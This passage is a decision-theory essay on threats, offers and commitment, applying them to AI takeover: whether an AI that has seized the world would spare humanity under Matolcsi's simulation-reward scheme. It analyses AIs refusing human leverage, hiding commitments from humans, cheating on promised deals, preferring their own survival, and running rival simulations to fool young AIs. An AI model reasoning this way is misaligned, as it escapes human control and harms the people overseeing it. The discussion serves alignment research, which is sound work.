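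Dr. Evil can count bluffers with the responsive threateners, since he loses nothing by refusing them. For the stranger who is honest 1 per cent of the time, the unconditional share is then 1 per cent. Refusing is the better policy if the stranger has named one copy, but if he has named 999, surrendering is better for anyone who wants the best total. So updatelessness does not by itself guarantee refusal. If Dr. Evil follows UDT but believes that the PDF would have built Dup whatever he was like, he cannot deter the threat by refusing, and he surrenders if he cares about Dup as much as himself.

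Poor prediction raises the loss from refusing, as unconditional threats do. Let *e* be the chance that a responsive threatener wrongly expects a refuser to yield, makes the threat, and carries it out. The loss from refusing is then *H*(*s* + *er*). With one copy and an *e* of 5 per cent, refusing does better only if the unconditional share is below about 5.3 per cent, down from 10 per cent. With an *e* of 10 per cent, the limit is zero, so refusing never does better. If threateners are just as likely to target refusers as yielders, a reputation for refusing prevents no threats, and the better policy depends only on the sizes of *C* and *H*.

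Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case with no unconditional threateners, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret ruinous to both her and her victim, at a cost to each of $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses. The break-even error rate is 0.1 per cent, which is again *C*/*H*. At 0.11 per cent refusing would cost $1,100, and the follower of FDT pays. (The paper prints this second rate as 0.011 per cent, which must be a slip, since at that rate refusing costs only $110.)

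All this assumes that Dr. Evil cares what happens to the copies. For the selfish man who would weld his controls before any message came, *H* is zero, and the best policy is to refuse every threat, no matter how many threateners are unconditional. His change of heart on reading the message is an example of a problem Dai lists as open. Values that refer to "me" or "here" don't stay consistent as one's situation changes. UDT avoids this problem by assuming that the agent has no such values, although people seem to have them.

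The same reasoning can also produce unconditional threateners. In an example from LessWrong, Alice announces that she will hunt down Bob and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat only makes her worse off, so a CDT agent in her place would let it go. A UDT agent would carry it out, provided that people rarely steal from someone with that policy. A reader who refuses threats on principle may therefore face someone who will carry them out even at a loss.

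### An AI that could keep everything

*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) argues that we should not expect an AI following one of these theories to spare humanity out of general cooperativeness. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor's behaviour depends on its choice. With the standard prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. If someone has filled the boxes without considering what the agent will do, the agent takes both.

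Soares imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and could turn the whole reachable universe into them. Some people promise that if the AI gives them half the universe, they will use part of it to run many copies of the AI as it was when it made the decision, and will reward it with 1 per cent of the universe in paperclips for its generosity. The AI then cannot tell whether it is the original or one of the copies.

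If the AI keeps everything, the people never get the resources to run any copies, and it scores 1. If it gives up half, it keeps 0.5 and receives a reward of 0.01, totaling 0.51, so it keeps everything. Running more copies would make an AI that had given up half more confident that it was in a simulation, but would not add any paperclips. To change its mind, the people would have to return the entire half it had given them. They could do better only if the reward came from somewhere else, such as a world in which humanity had kept control without the AI's help.

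An AI that valued only its own observations would be a harder case. Suppose it wants to keep a reward signal at 1. In the few worlds where humanity survives, people could run an enormous number of copies of it and give a reward of 0 to every copy that tried to betray them. The AI would then think it was almost certainly a copy, and under the break-even calculation it would comply.

Soares considers this scheme a threat and expects the AI to ignore it. He argues that an AI that gives in to threats will attract them, and will end up in a universe with many copies of itself that receive an average reward of 0.5. An AI that doesn't give in will very probably be the only copy in its universe, with a reward of 1. One objection is that people might run so many copies that refusing would lose more reward in total. Soares answers that this ignores everyone else the AI might meet. If it gives in to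 people who seem unable to respond to its policy, others will have reason to alter their own minds and hide the evidence, so that they seem unable to respond too.

He also doubts that the people proposing the scheme are unconditional threateners. They want to make the threat because it might work. To influence the AI, they would have to spend resources punishing it even after seeing that it was certain to refuse.

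Soares admits that such an agent can yield to people who would punish it regardless, if yielding would give nobody else a motive to imitate them. Its behaviour depends on the mix of opponents it expects. He illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. Normally the agent defects, since the rock can't respond. But if only a tenth of its opponents are rocks, and the others cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock, it cooperates with the rock too. Soares weights the mix by wealth, and his "pretty-strong guess" is that the weighted mix favours refusing threats.

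Suppose that humanity survives in one world in a thousand and then runs a million copies. An AI that refuses an unconditional threat loses 1,000 units of reward in expectation, while one that yields loses 0.5. By the inequality, an AI that adds up the reward of all its copies should refuse only if fewer than one such threatener in 2,000 is unconditional. Soares gives reasons to think that unconditional threateners are rare, but they don't establish that they are this rare. An AI that cared about the average reward within each world could lose at most 0.001 by refusing, so it should refuse however many threateners are unconditional. Soares's conclusion about this AI therefore depends on how it values its copies as well as on its decision theory.

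### The refuser who receives a threat anyway

If responsive threateners predict perfectly, they never threaten someone whose policy is to refuse. He receives threats only from unconditional threateners, who carry out the harm every time he refuses. His policy benefits him only by deterring the responsive threateners. A Dr. Evil who understands this knows, as he reads the message, that refusing will lead to torture in the laboratory.

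Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. In mechanical blackmail, their agent refuses even though she knows from the letter that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the secret will come out. They defend her by arguing that agents with her policy do better on average and that she has no wish to become a different kind of agent. They also limit their claim to problems they call fair, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. If Dr. Evil had known all along that the PDF was unconditional, FDT would have had him weigh the torture against the plan like anyone else. The policy is painful when refusal is the better policy against the mix of threateners but the actual sender is an exception.

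A policy can also make exceptions. Dr. Evil could resolve to refuse every threat unless it comes with proof that the sender never considered his likely answer. This would spare him the worst cases, provided that nobody could fake the proof. If responsive threateners could fake it, they would all do so, and the exception would do him more harm than good.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions the standard by which FDT does better than its rivals. He uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. You can see a million dollars in one and a thousand in the other, so taking both will certainly leave you a thousand dollars richer than taking only the million. Schwarz considers taking both rational, although almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most of those who take both leave with a thousand. On this view,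 a profitable disposition doesn't make every act that comes from it rational. Dr. Evil may therefore be foolish to refuse now, even if it may have been wise to become a man who refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted from life. They find it strange that the correct theory of rationality would be one we'd hide from people we love. They also deny that an FDT agent believes it can change the past. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent compares several acts even though only one was ever going to happen, and an FDT agent likewise compares several hypothetical outputs of a function that has only one actual output.

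A problem on Dai's list shows the limits of the appeal to results. Suppose 99 per cent of a population follows FDT, 1 per cent follows CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. They meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, and two defectors get $1,000 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. FDT followers cooperate, because nearly everyone they meet reasons as they do, and average $990,000. CDT followers defect and average $991,000. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the comparison is unfair because the two groups face different opponents, but they concede that they have no formal definition of fairness.

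### What would have been different

To apply FDT, Dr. Evil also has to know what else would have been different if his decision procedure had returned a different answer, and nobody knows how to work that out in general. It means asking how the world would look if a mathematical truth were false. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent is given a graph of the dependencies and don't define an operator for such counterfactuals. They say that finding a way to work out the graph is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Dai's original rule has a similar gap, which he fills with an unexplained "mathematical intuition subroutine". Soares now uses the name "logical decision theory" for the finished theory, whatever it proves to be, and gives logical counterfactuals as an example of what is missing.

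The gap hardly matters for Dup, because an exact duplicate will clearly give the same answer, but it matters a good deal for the PDF. Suppose an analyst there once skimmed Dr. Evil's file and wrote "will probably fold". If the analyst would have judged him differently had his decision procedure been different, the PDF is responsive and refusing protects him. If the analyst writes the same about every villain, the PDF is in effect unconditional. Anyone who assigns values to *r*, *s* and *e* in the inequality has already assumed an answer to whether the judgement depends on his procedure. Dai adds that UDT was designed for an agent that can read its own source code and treat such questions as mathematics, which people can't do.

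### Caring only about the actual world

Anthony DiGiovanni objects to updatelessness itself, in an exchange with Dai in the comments on Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He cares only about the real world, whereas UDT has an agent act as if it also cared about worlds it knows are unreal, such as the one where Omega's coin landed tails. The usual justification is that a rational person's earlier and later choices should be consistent. DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to accept that requirement, and he thinks it would be a mistake to pretend his preferences were different. Someone who cared about everyone in the real world could make the same objection, so it doesn't depend on selfishness.

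Dai replied that someone who cares only about the real world will sometimes want to bind his later self, which is puzzling because the later self has the same goal and knows more about which world is real.

DiGiovanni doesn't find it odd. In a case he takes from Derek Parfit, a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the man will pay him once they reach town. In the desert, the man wants to be someone who will pay. At the cash machine, he is already safe and would be better off keeping his money. DiGiovanni thinks that the man's incentives have changed with his situation. Dai's puzzle shows that this position has a drawback, since such a man would buy a device that forced him to pay the driver later, but it doesn't show that the position is inconsistent.

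How much the objection helps Dr. Evil's threatener depends on what the frequencies *r* and *s* describe. Suppose there is only one possible threatener, and Dr. Evil was unsure which kind it was. Once an unconditional threat has arrived, the benefits of refusing exist only in a world that isn't real, so they give someone who shares DiGiovanni's values no reason to refuse. But if many threateners actually exist, and most of them have studied Dr. Evil and left him alone, the benefits are real. He can care only about the actual world and still count them, as long as he accepts that those threateners' forecasts depend on the procedure he is now using. A follower of CDT would not accept that, so the dispute in this case is about dependence and no longer about whether other worlds are real.

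Dai himself wrote in the same exchange that he "no longer fully endorse[s] UDT". He still thinks it is better than any other specific approach he knows, but it has many unsolved problems, and he thinks someone may eventually replace it. If he follows something like it in future, he expects it will be because it seems right to him then, not because he once committed to it. He objects more strongly to building UDT into AI systems, because they would keep using it until they decided to stop, and they would never decide to stop if using UDT always leads to choosing to keep it, as its supporters hope.

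## Telling a threat from an offer

Someone who refuses threats on principle has to know which proposals are threats. When Stuart Armstrong described his confined AI in 2010, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he would ignore blackmail but respond to trades that benefit both sides. This seemed obvious to him, but he wasn't sure how to derive it because it relied on unsolved parts of decision theory. The break-even calculation gives Dr. Evil the same threshold whether the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) threatens torture or promises a reward of the same size, so he can't use it to tell a threat from an offer.

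An agent that mistakes an offer for a threat turns down something good. If it mistakes a threat for an offer, it gives in, and anyone who can predict its behavior learns that threatening it works.

### Three tests for a threat

Under one test, a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the recipient worse off than if the proposer had done nothing. It is an offer if refusing leaves him no worse off and accepting leaves him better off. A Dr. Evil who cares about his copies would rather have no Dup than a tortured one, so the PDF's message is a threat. If the PDF had promised Dup a comfortable life either way and a reward for surrendering, it would have made an offer.

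Another test is whether the proposer would lose anything by carrying out the harm. Once Dr. Evil has refused, torturing Dup takes staff and equipment and gains the PDF nothing. A proposer who would still gain from the harm is only warning of what he means to do anyway. This test doesn't separate threats from offers, because the proposer also loses something by giving a promised reward once it can no longer influence anyone. It is more useful for judging whether to believe a proposal.

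A third test is whether the proposer acts only because he expects the proposal to work. A responsive threatener does, but so does a shopkeeper, who stocks goods only because he expects people to buy them. Nate Soares therefore combines this test with the first. He calls a proposal a threat "in the technical sense" if the target would be better off had nobody made it, and if the proposer would have had no reason to make it to someone certain to refuse. This definition fits the argument for refusing, since a known policy of refusal prevents exactly these proposals.

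Under Soares's definition, an unconditional threatener doesn't make threats, because he would act the same way towards someone certain to refuse. Most people would still call his demand a threat, but under this definition, a rule of refusing all threats doesn't cover every demand backed by torture.

### Harm already under way, and rewards withheld

Another participant in the 2010 discussion imagined an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and then offers to stop permanently in exchange for something. We should refuse if it began the torture as blackmail, but accept if it began because it enjoys torture, since it would then have tortured them anyway.

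Suppose the PDF tortures Dup for its own amusement and will stop if Dr. Evil surrenders. If Dr. Evil cares about Dup as much as himself, refusing is worth 10 − 100 = −90 to him, and surrendering is worth 0. He would have had 10 if the PDF had done nothing, so this is a threat by the first test. But refusing can't prevent torture that the PDF would have carried out regardless. The better comparison is with what the PDF would have done if it had been certain he would refuse. It would still have tortured Dup, leaving him at −90, so the chance to stop the torture by surrendering is an offer worth 90 to him.

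The answer then depends on the AI's motive, which Dr. Evil may be unable to see. The AI might also have misjudged him and started the torture as blackmail, in which case his refusal comes too late to prevent it. The participant who raised the case worried that errors like this could leave both sides stuck, and wondered whether a refuser should depart from his policy one time in 10,000. Also, a proposer who knows that Dr. Evil pays genuine sadists has a reason to become one, or to pretend to be one. To guard against this, Dr. Evil would have to consider why the proposer enjoys torture as well as whether it does.

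Rewards raise a different difficulty, because what counts as a loss depends on what the target values. Participants in the 2010 discussion argued about whether anyone could extort an AI that wants only paperclips by making paperclips and threatening to melt them. An AI that counts the paperclips at the end of the universe would mind only the wasted energy. One that counts how long each paperclip exists would be glad of the extra paperclips, even if they later melted.

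The same thing happens with copies. Suppose an AI receives a reward of 1 for as long as it controls its world. People make 999 copies of it and give each copy 1 if it complies with their demand and 0 if it refuses. Before the copies existed, the AI's total and average reward were both 1. If it refuses, the total is still 1, but the average falls to 0.001. The demand is therefore an offer to an AI that adds up its copies' rewards and a threat to one that averages them.

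| Proposal | Is someone who refuses worse off than if the proposer had done nothing? | Would the proposer act the same way towards a certain refuser? | Soares's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture for refusing, from a responsive threatener | Yes | No | Threat |
| Torture for refusing, from an unconditional threatener | Yes | Yes | Not a threat |
| Torture for amusement, which stops on surrender | Yes | Yes | Not a threat |
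| Reward for complying, to an AI that adds up its copies' rewards | No | No | Not a threat |
| The same reward, to an AI that averages them | Yes | No | Threat |

The table assumes that Dr. Evil cares about his copies. If he is selfish and hasn't yet received a message, none of these proposals makes him worse off. After reading the message, he may think that he would not have existed without the PDF. He then has to compare torture with never having lived to decide whether it leaves him worse off.

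### Ten planets for sparing humanity

David Matolcsi designed his 2024 proposal to be an offer. He wants an AI that has taken over the world to have a reason to let people live, and he expects more successful versions of humanity to provide the reward. The proposal has four steps.

1. Humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, and settles a large part of the universe.
2. Our descendants run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations must deceive a young AI that is only just capable of taking over the world. If computers can't manage this, our descendants can use real planets under a false sky.
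3. When an AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes capable enough to find out whether its world is simulated.
4. If the AI complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe, which it may use as it likes as long as it tortures no one. If it doesn't comply, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

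An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible. If its world is real, sparing humanity costs it one planet, and it can still take the rest of the universe. If its world is simulated, sparing humanity earns it ten. With a credence of *q* that it is in a simulation, sparing humanity is worth

10*q* − (1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 1

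planets, so it should spare humanity if *q* is above 1/11. This is Dr. Evil's threshold again, because the original's sacrifice is once more a tenth of what the copy has at stake.

Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets if it left some human population alive and free, and up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to. He doesn't expect these terms to prevent killing during the takeover, because the AI would give up a few planets to improve its chance of winning the whole universe.

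Ten planets may also be far too little to compensate the AI for sparing people. If sparing them slows its expansion by a year, some galaxies will move out of its reach and rival civilisations may claim others. Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, which is still far more than ten planets. He thinks enough people alive today would give up a ten-millionth of humanity's future resources to have people spared.

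*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, the essay by Soares that Matolcsi was answering, describes an obstacle that this scheme avoids. People who consider releasing an AI in return for half the universe must be able to tell whether it will keep its word, but an AI that plans to cheat can make the same arguments as an honest one and has a strong incentive to look trustworthy. In Matolcsi's version, the simulators reward the AI only after they have seen what it did, and their own superintelligences check that the change to its code will last.

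### Whether the proposal is a threat after all

Matolcsi wants every AI that the simulators create, including those that refuse, to end up satisfied with having been created. His reasons are mainly moral, but he also wants to keep an AI from treating the scheme as a threat and ignoring it. This seems to work for the paperclip maximiser, since a simulated AI that refuses gets no paperclips and the real one keeps everything it would have had anyway.

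The case is less clear for an AI that cares only about its own survival. Matolcsi thinks such an AI might give up far more than one planet. If it handed power to a successor that shared human aims, its simulators would guarantee its survival. They would give it a 50 per cent chance if it only left people alone, and at most 25 per cent if it harmed people unnecessarily. Even a small chance of survival seems better to such an AI than never having existed, so Matolcsi can say that the scheme harms no one.

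Soares disagrees when the AI weighs experiences by how many of its copies have them. Suppose that an uncooperative AI in the real world would certainly survive. If someone makes a million simulated copies that each have a 25 per cent chance of surviving, the share of its instances that survive falls to about a quarter. The AI would prefer that nobody had made the copies, and nobody would have made them if the AI were certain to refuse. Both men are right, but they make different comparisons. Matolcsi asks whether a particular copy is better off than if it had never existed, and Soares asks whether the AI, counting all its copies, is better off than without the scheme.

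Matolcsi's promise also creates an exception that no compensation could remove. If an AI was constantly miserable but still didn't want to be shut down, humane simulators would refuse to copy it. The real AI could work this out, conclude that it was not in one of their simulations, and kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely and would accept this risk rather than create lives that never become worth having.

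### Whether the number of simulations matters

Soares first objected that an AI would turn down the offer however many simulations people ran. He imagined that humanity survives in one in a billion branches of reality and runs a trillion convincing simulations there, so that simulated AIs outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1. An AI that wanted to control as much of reality as possible would still gain more by taking its own universe than by accepting a small reward in so few branches. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the AI would have to give up only one planet, which Soares had missed. Soares acknowledged that this made the trade worthwhile if the reward was large enough. In Greenblatt's version, the AI gives up less than a hundred-millionth of its own universe and receives, on average, a millionth of a universe elsewhere.

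Soares still argued that the number of simulations didn't matter. An AI that only adds up planets is indifferent between a million copies that receive ten planets each and one copy that receives ten million. Matolcsi agreed about such an AI but doubted that the first AI to take over would necessarily reason that way. It might follow something like causal decision theory and care a great deal about whether it was probably simulated. Simulations should take few resources compared with the planets given away, so he would run a million of them to persuade that AI as well.

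Greenblatt thinks that if the AI follows evidential or updateless decision theory, accurately predicting its behaviour would work as well as simulating it, and would avoid creating beings who might suffer. Matolcsi thinks there is about a 50% chance that finding out how such AIs behave would require some kind of simulation anyway.

### Who would pay

If humanity has failed in our world, someone elsewhere has to make the payment. Soares and Matolcsi mostly discuss this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. Branches with likelier outcomes have more weight. Suppose we would survive only if 75 quantum events, each with a probability of one half, all turned out in our favour. The surviving branches would then have 2^−75 of the total weight, or about 1 part in 4 × 10^22. Soares calculates that even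 if the survivors gave away their entire universe, they could hardly buy one star for each branch that failed.

He offered 2^−75 as the point at which the survivors have too little to trade for a star, not as an estimate of our chances. The figure also measures something different from a person's credence that humanity will succeed. Someone might give humanity an even chance because he doesn't know whether controlling advanced AI is easy or hard. If it is easy, almost every branch may succeed. If it is hard, almost every branch may fail, leaving few survivors to trade on behalf of the rest.

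Matolcsi found it hard to believe that chance could matter so little. A war over Taiwan, he noted, might halt chip production and give people more time. He also argued that if the outcome were already so nearly fixed, Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria than by working on AI safety. Soares replied that much depends on when the branches separate. Fifty years ago, 75 lucky events would very likely have been enough to change the outcome, because they could have changed who was born, but they would very likely not be enough once an AI's factories are closing in on people. However, the earlier the branches separate, the more failed worlds the survivors have to rescue, and the less reason they have to care about ours in particular.

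Greenblatt suggested that other civilisations, including alien ones, could contribute. Many may be about as uncertain of success as we are, so they would all benefit from an arrangement in which those that succeed pay for those that fail, much as people buy insurance before they know whether they will fall ill. Soares made a rough estimate of what this would provide. If each survivor spends a millionth of its resources, one civilisation in a thousand survives, and costs and competing offers reduce the value by another factor of a thousand, then each failed civilisation receives a trillionth of a universe. That would buy a great many planets, but the AI might lose 10,000 times as much from a year's delay. Soares also thought that failures would tend to occur together, because if controlling AI is too hard for us, it is probably too hard for civilisations that looked about as competent.

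He also objected that the survivors wouldn't know exactly which civilisations had failed or what their AIs wanted. They would have to divide their rewards among a huge number of plausible AIs that never existed, leaving almost nothing for the real ones. He withdrew this objection when Matolcsi persuaded him it was wrong, while the two men were drafting terms for a bet on the question. Simulators could watch for real aliens who were about to lose control of an AI and use them as their sample. Even without such a sample, AIs should accept the trade if the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs' goals don't differ predictably from the real ones'. AIs as a group would then control more than if they had all refused.

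Soares still thought the scheme amounts to a simpler one in which aliens buy us. Instead of hiding and then paying an AI two stars for giving up one, they could approach it openly, buy its creators for one star, and give it a second star. Described this way, the transaction is an ordinary sale and doesn't resemble a threat. He expected such buyers to have many strange purposes, so our future would more likely be weird than pleasant, but he conceded that a non-negligible share of them might be honouring a bargain instead of following a whim.

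### Promises that nobody can enforce

Wei Dai doubts that anyone today can promise these payments, because nothing we do now would bind the people who control resources after advanced AI arrives. Matolcsi admits that his commitment is just his present self yelling at his future self to rescue people in less fortunate worlds, even if he is safe by then and would rather keep the planets. Dai compares this to a child yelling at his adult self to spend any fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore.

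Matolcsi thinks an adult would probably keep a solemn childhood promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of their money. Dai replies that small fractions seem cheap to us because extra money does less for us as we grow richer. Future people who want to create as much value as possible may have a use for every planet, so a hundred-millionth of their resources would matter far more to them. Matolcsi promises to remember how frightening our situation is. If no serious new objection appears, he will argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it.

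A doubtful promise can still influence an AI. If it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the simulators will pay, the expected reward falls from ten planets to five and the break-even credence rises from 1/11 to 1/6. If the chance of payment is 1 per cent, the AI must be at least 91 per cent confident that it is in a simulation. Larger payments would lower the threshold but give the simulators more reason to break the promise.

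### The race to commit first

Binding oneself can also be dangerous, because a threatener can do it too. Suppose Dr. Evil cares about Dup as much as himself. He loses nothing if he keeps his plan and nobody is tortured, 10 if he surrenders, and 100 if the PDF carries out the torture. The PDF gains 10 if he surrenders and loses 1 if it has to carry out the torture. Each cell gives his result first and the PDF's second.

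| | The PDF threatens only people it expects to yield | The PDF threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Evil yields | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Dr. Evil refuses | 0, 0 | −100, −1 |

Dr. Evil and the PDF each want to commit before the other does. The PDF does best to leave Dr. Evil alone if it sees that he has already committed to refusing, and he does best to yield if he sees that it has already committed to threatening everyone. If both commit without checking whether the other has, the PDF tortures Dup and gains nothing. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem. The pressure to commit first also discourages careful thought, so someone may bind himself to a policy that he would have rejected after thinking for an hour.

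Refusing to check whether a threatener is committed doesn't obviously help the victim. A participant in the 2010 discussion asked why anyone would check, since a threatener who can't prove his commitment has less power. Someone answered that the threatener might also have committed to punishing anyone who refuses to check. The first participant then asked how the victim would come to believe that, and the same question arises for each further commitment.

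Likewise, a commitment to refuse deters only those who can read it. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* describes an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that humans can't understand. The AI cooperates with anyone who can find the password and cheats everyone else. A threatener could use the same trick to seem harmless to Dr. Evil while showing its commitment only to more capable minds.

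Agents that follow updateless or functional decision theory never need to commit early, but they still face the problem. If the PDF also follows one of these theories, each side may expect the other to give way, and neither theory yet specifies whose policy should adapt to whose.

Dr. Evil could yield occasionally. If he yields with probability *y*, a threat is worth 10*y* − (1 − *y*) to the PDF, which is zero when *y* is 1/11. He can therefore yield slightly less than one time in eleven without making threats profitable. This lowers his expected loss from an unconditional threat only slightly, from 100 to about 92. He could yield more often if the PDF lost more by carrying out the threat. For example, he could yield almost half the time if carrying out the torture lowered the PDF's payoff by 10 instead of 1.

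### Making a failed threat harmless

Researchers associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk have proposed a way to reduce the harm of the worst outcome without settling who should give in. Before any message arrives, Dr. Evil would adopt a surrogate goal, which means he would come to mind some harmless event, such as a green lamp coming on in a laboratory, exactly as much as he minds the torture of a copy. The PDF could then threaten to light the lamp instead. He would surrender just as often as before, so the PDF would lose nothing by switching. If he refused, the lamp would come on and nobody would be in pain, so the −100 in the table would become 0 by his old values.

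For the surrogate goal to work, the PDF must know about it and believe it is real. Dr. Evil must not resist threats to light the lamp more stubbornly than threats of torture because he remembers that the lamp is harmless, or the PDF will go back to threatening torture. Lighting the lamp should also take the PDF about as many resources as torture would. If it took none, any chance that Dr. Evil might yield would make the threat worthwhile, and he would receive more threats. Dup must have the surrogate goal as well. If the PDF makes him from a brain scan that predates the change, he will still fear torture and not the lamp.

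People can't choose what to dread, but an AI's designers have some influence over its goals, so the idea suits an AI better than it suits Dr. Evil. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a general version in which people let representatives play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves each of those people at least as well off, however the representatives would have played the original game, so nobody needs to estimate how likely conflict is. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the representatives, such as that they treat two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that, under some assumptions, finding these improvements is computationally hard.

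Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues later studied players who submit programs that can read one another's code and renegotiate if they are heading for a bad outcome. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that will renegotiate if needed. Each can then expect at least the lowest payoff they would receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the table, the efficient outcomes are the PDF leaving Dr. Evil alone and Dr. Evil surrendering. Renegotiation would therefore keep him from losing 100, but he might still lose 10.

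## Simulators who want opposite things

Dr. Evil can use a surrogate goal or renegotiate only if the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) cooperates, but he can make copies of himself without its help. In what Elga, crediting Stephanie Lewis, calls a "brain race", Dr. Evil fills his battlestation with brains in vats that face torture if they surrender. When the message arrives, refusing is dangerous for its reader if he is Dup, and surrendering is dangerous if he is one of the brains.

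### What the majority of copies decides

Suppose that the PDF has made *N* copies and Dr. Evil has made *K* brains. The plan is worth 10 to the original, and torture is worth −100 to anyone. Elga's INDIFFERENCE gives the reader the same credence in each of the 1 + *N* + *K* positions he might occupy, so refusing is better than surrendering by

(10 − 100*N* + 100*K*)/(1 + *N* + *K*).

| The PDF's copies | Dr. Evil's brains | Advantage of refusing | Decision |
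|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −45 | Surrender |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 | Refuse |
| 1 | 300 | 99 | Refuse |
| 3,000 | 300 | −82 | Surrender |
| 3,000 | 3 million | 99.8 | Refuse |

One brain is enough to offset Dup, because the two tortures balance and the original's 10 then tips the decision towards refusing. After that, the side with more copies prevails, but only because both sides threaten the same torture. If the torture threatened in the PDF were 1,000, 31 copies would outweigh 300 brains.

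A referee for Elga's paper objected that Dr. Evil believes in the brains only because he remembers installing them, so if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga replies, as he did about Dr. Evil's childhood memories, that the memory shows what happened to Dr. Evil but not who is remembering it.

The defence has a drawback for anyone who cares about the copies. If each side has made a million copies, a million people suffer whether all the readers refuse or all surrender. Dr. Evil also loses confidence that he is the original as soon as he installs the brains. With 300 of them, his credence is 1/301 even if nobody sends him a message.

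### An AI that simulates its own past

Lucius Bushnaq described a similar race in a comment on Matolcsi's proposal to reward simulated AIs for sparing humanity. An AI that had wiped out humanity could run its own simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. The simulations would need only enough detail to fool a young AI. A young AI that knew this would no longer think its simulators were probably human.

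Let *p* be the chance that humanity wins and *s* the number of simulations it then runs. Let *t* be the number that the AI runs if it wins instead. The expected number of young AIs in human simulations is *ps*. If the AI wins, there are *t* simulated young AIs and one real one, so the expected number of these is (1 − *p*)(*t* + 1). A young AI that follows the self-indication assumption (SIA) divides its credence in proportion to these numbers. Its credence that humans are simulating it is therefore

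*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(*t* + 1)).

To bring this down to some small value *p*′, the winning AI needs

*t* + 1 = *s* × *p*(1 − *p*′) / (*p*′(1 − *p*)).

When *p* and *p*′ are both small, this is close to *sp*/*p*′, which is Bushnaq's figure. Suppose humanity has one chance in 1,000 of winning and would run a million simulations. Without rival simulations, the young AI is 99.9 per cent confident that humans are simulating it. About 100,000 rival simulations reduce that to 1 per cent. The AI needs only a tenth as many simulations as humanity because it wins 999 times as often. If the two sides were equally likely to win, it would need 99 million.

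The race depends on SIA. Under the self-sampling assumption, with only the young AIs in the reference class, the credence that humans are running the simulation is *p*, and neither side can change it by running more simulations.

Matolcsi replied that a rival also has to outbid humanity's reward, which takes more resources than running the simulations. In the example, humans would reward an expected 1,000 simulated AIs with ten planets each for sparing people. An AI that adds up planets would count 10,000 gained by sparing people, against the one it would lose by sparing them in the real world. The 100,000 rival simulations don't change this sum if nobody in them gains or loses by sparing people. To cancel humanity's offer, the winning AI would have to give each AI in those simulations about a tenth of a planet for not sparing people, or 10,000 planets in all to save one.

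Outbidding would make sense for such an AI only if humanity's expected offer were less than about twice what it would lose by sparing people. Matolcsi adds that some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, but an AI that values each planet equally would not. A paperclip maximiser also can't bribe copies that share its goal, because it would have turned the planets into paperclips anyway.

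An AI that wants only to survive is a harder case, because it can reward its copies simply by letting them live. Matolcsi concedes that such an AI might conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and let every copy survive. He doesn't know whether it would prefer this to handing power to a successor that shared human aims. He still expects it to leave people alive on Earth, since that would take few of its resources and improve its chances of survival if humans are simulating it.

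An AI that follows causal decision theory has no reason to run these simulations once it has won, because they can't affect what its younger self did. To have a reason, it would need to reason about policies or about what its choices are evidence of. But if it reasons that way and adds up planets, the number of simulations shouldn't sway it. The race therefore seems most likely with an AI that cares about its own survival or experiences and doesn't follow causal decision theory.

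Bushnaq also doubted that the race would be necessary. If Alice would beat Bob in a fight over a pie with probability 1 − *p*, they might settle by giving Bob a share of about *p*. Letting Bob simulate Alice in the worlds where he wins doesn't enlarge that share. If the AI must give up a fraction *c* of its universe to spare humanity, and humanity wins with probability *p*, humanity must give up about *c*/*p* of its own universe in the worlds where it wins. Matolcsi's upper estimate of *c* for a year's delay is a hundred-millionth. At that value, humanity would have to give up a hundred-thousandth of its universe if it had one chance in 1,000 of winning, which seems manageable, but all of it if it had one chance in 100 million.

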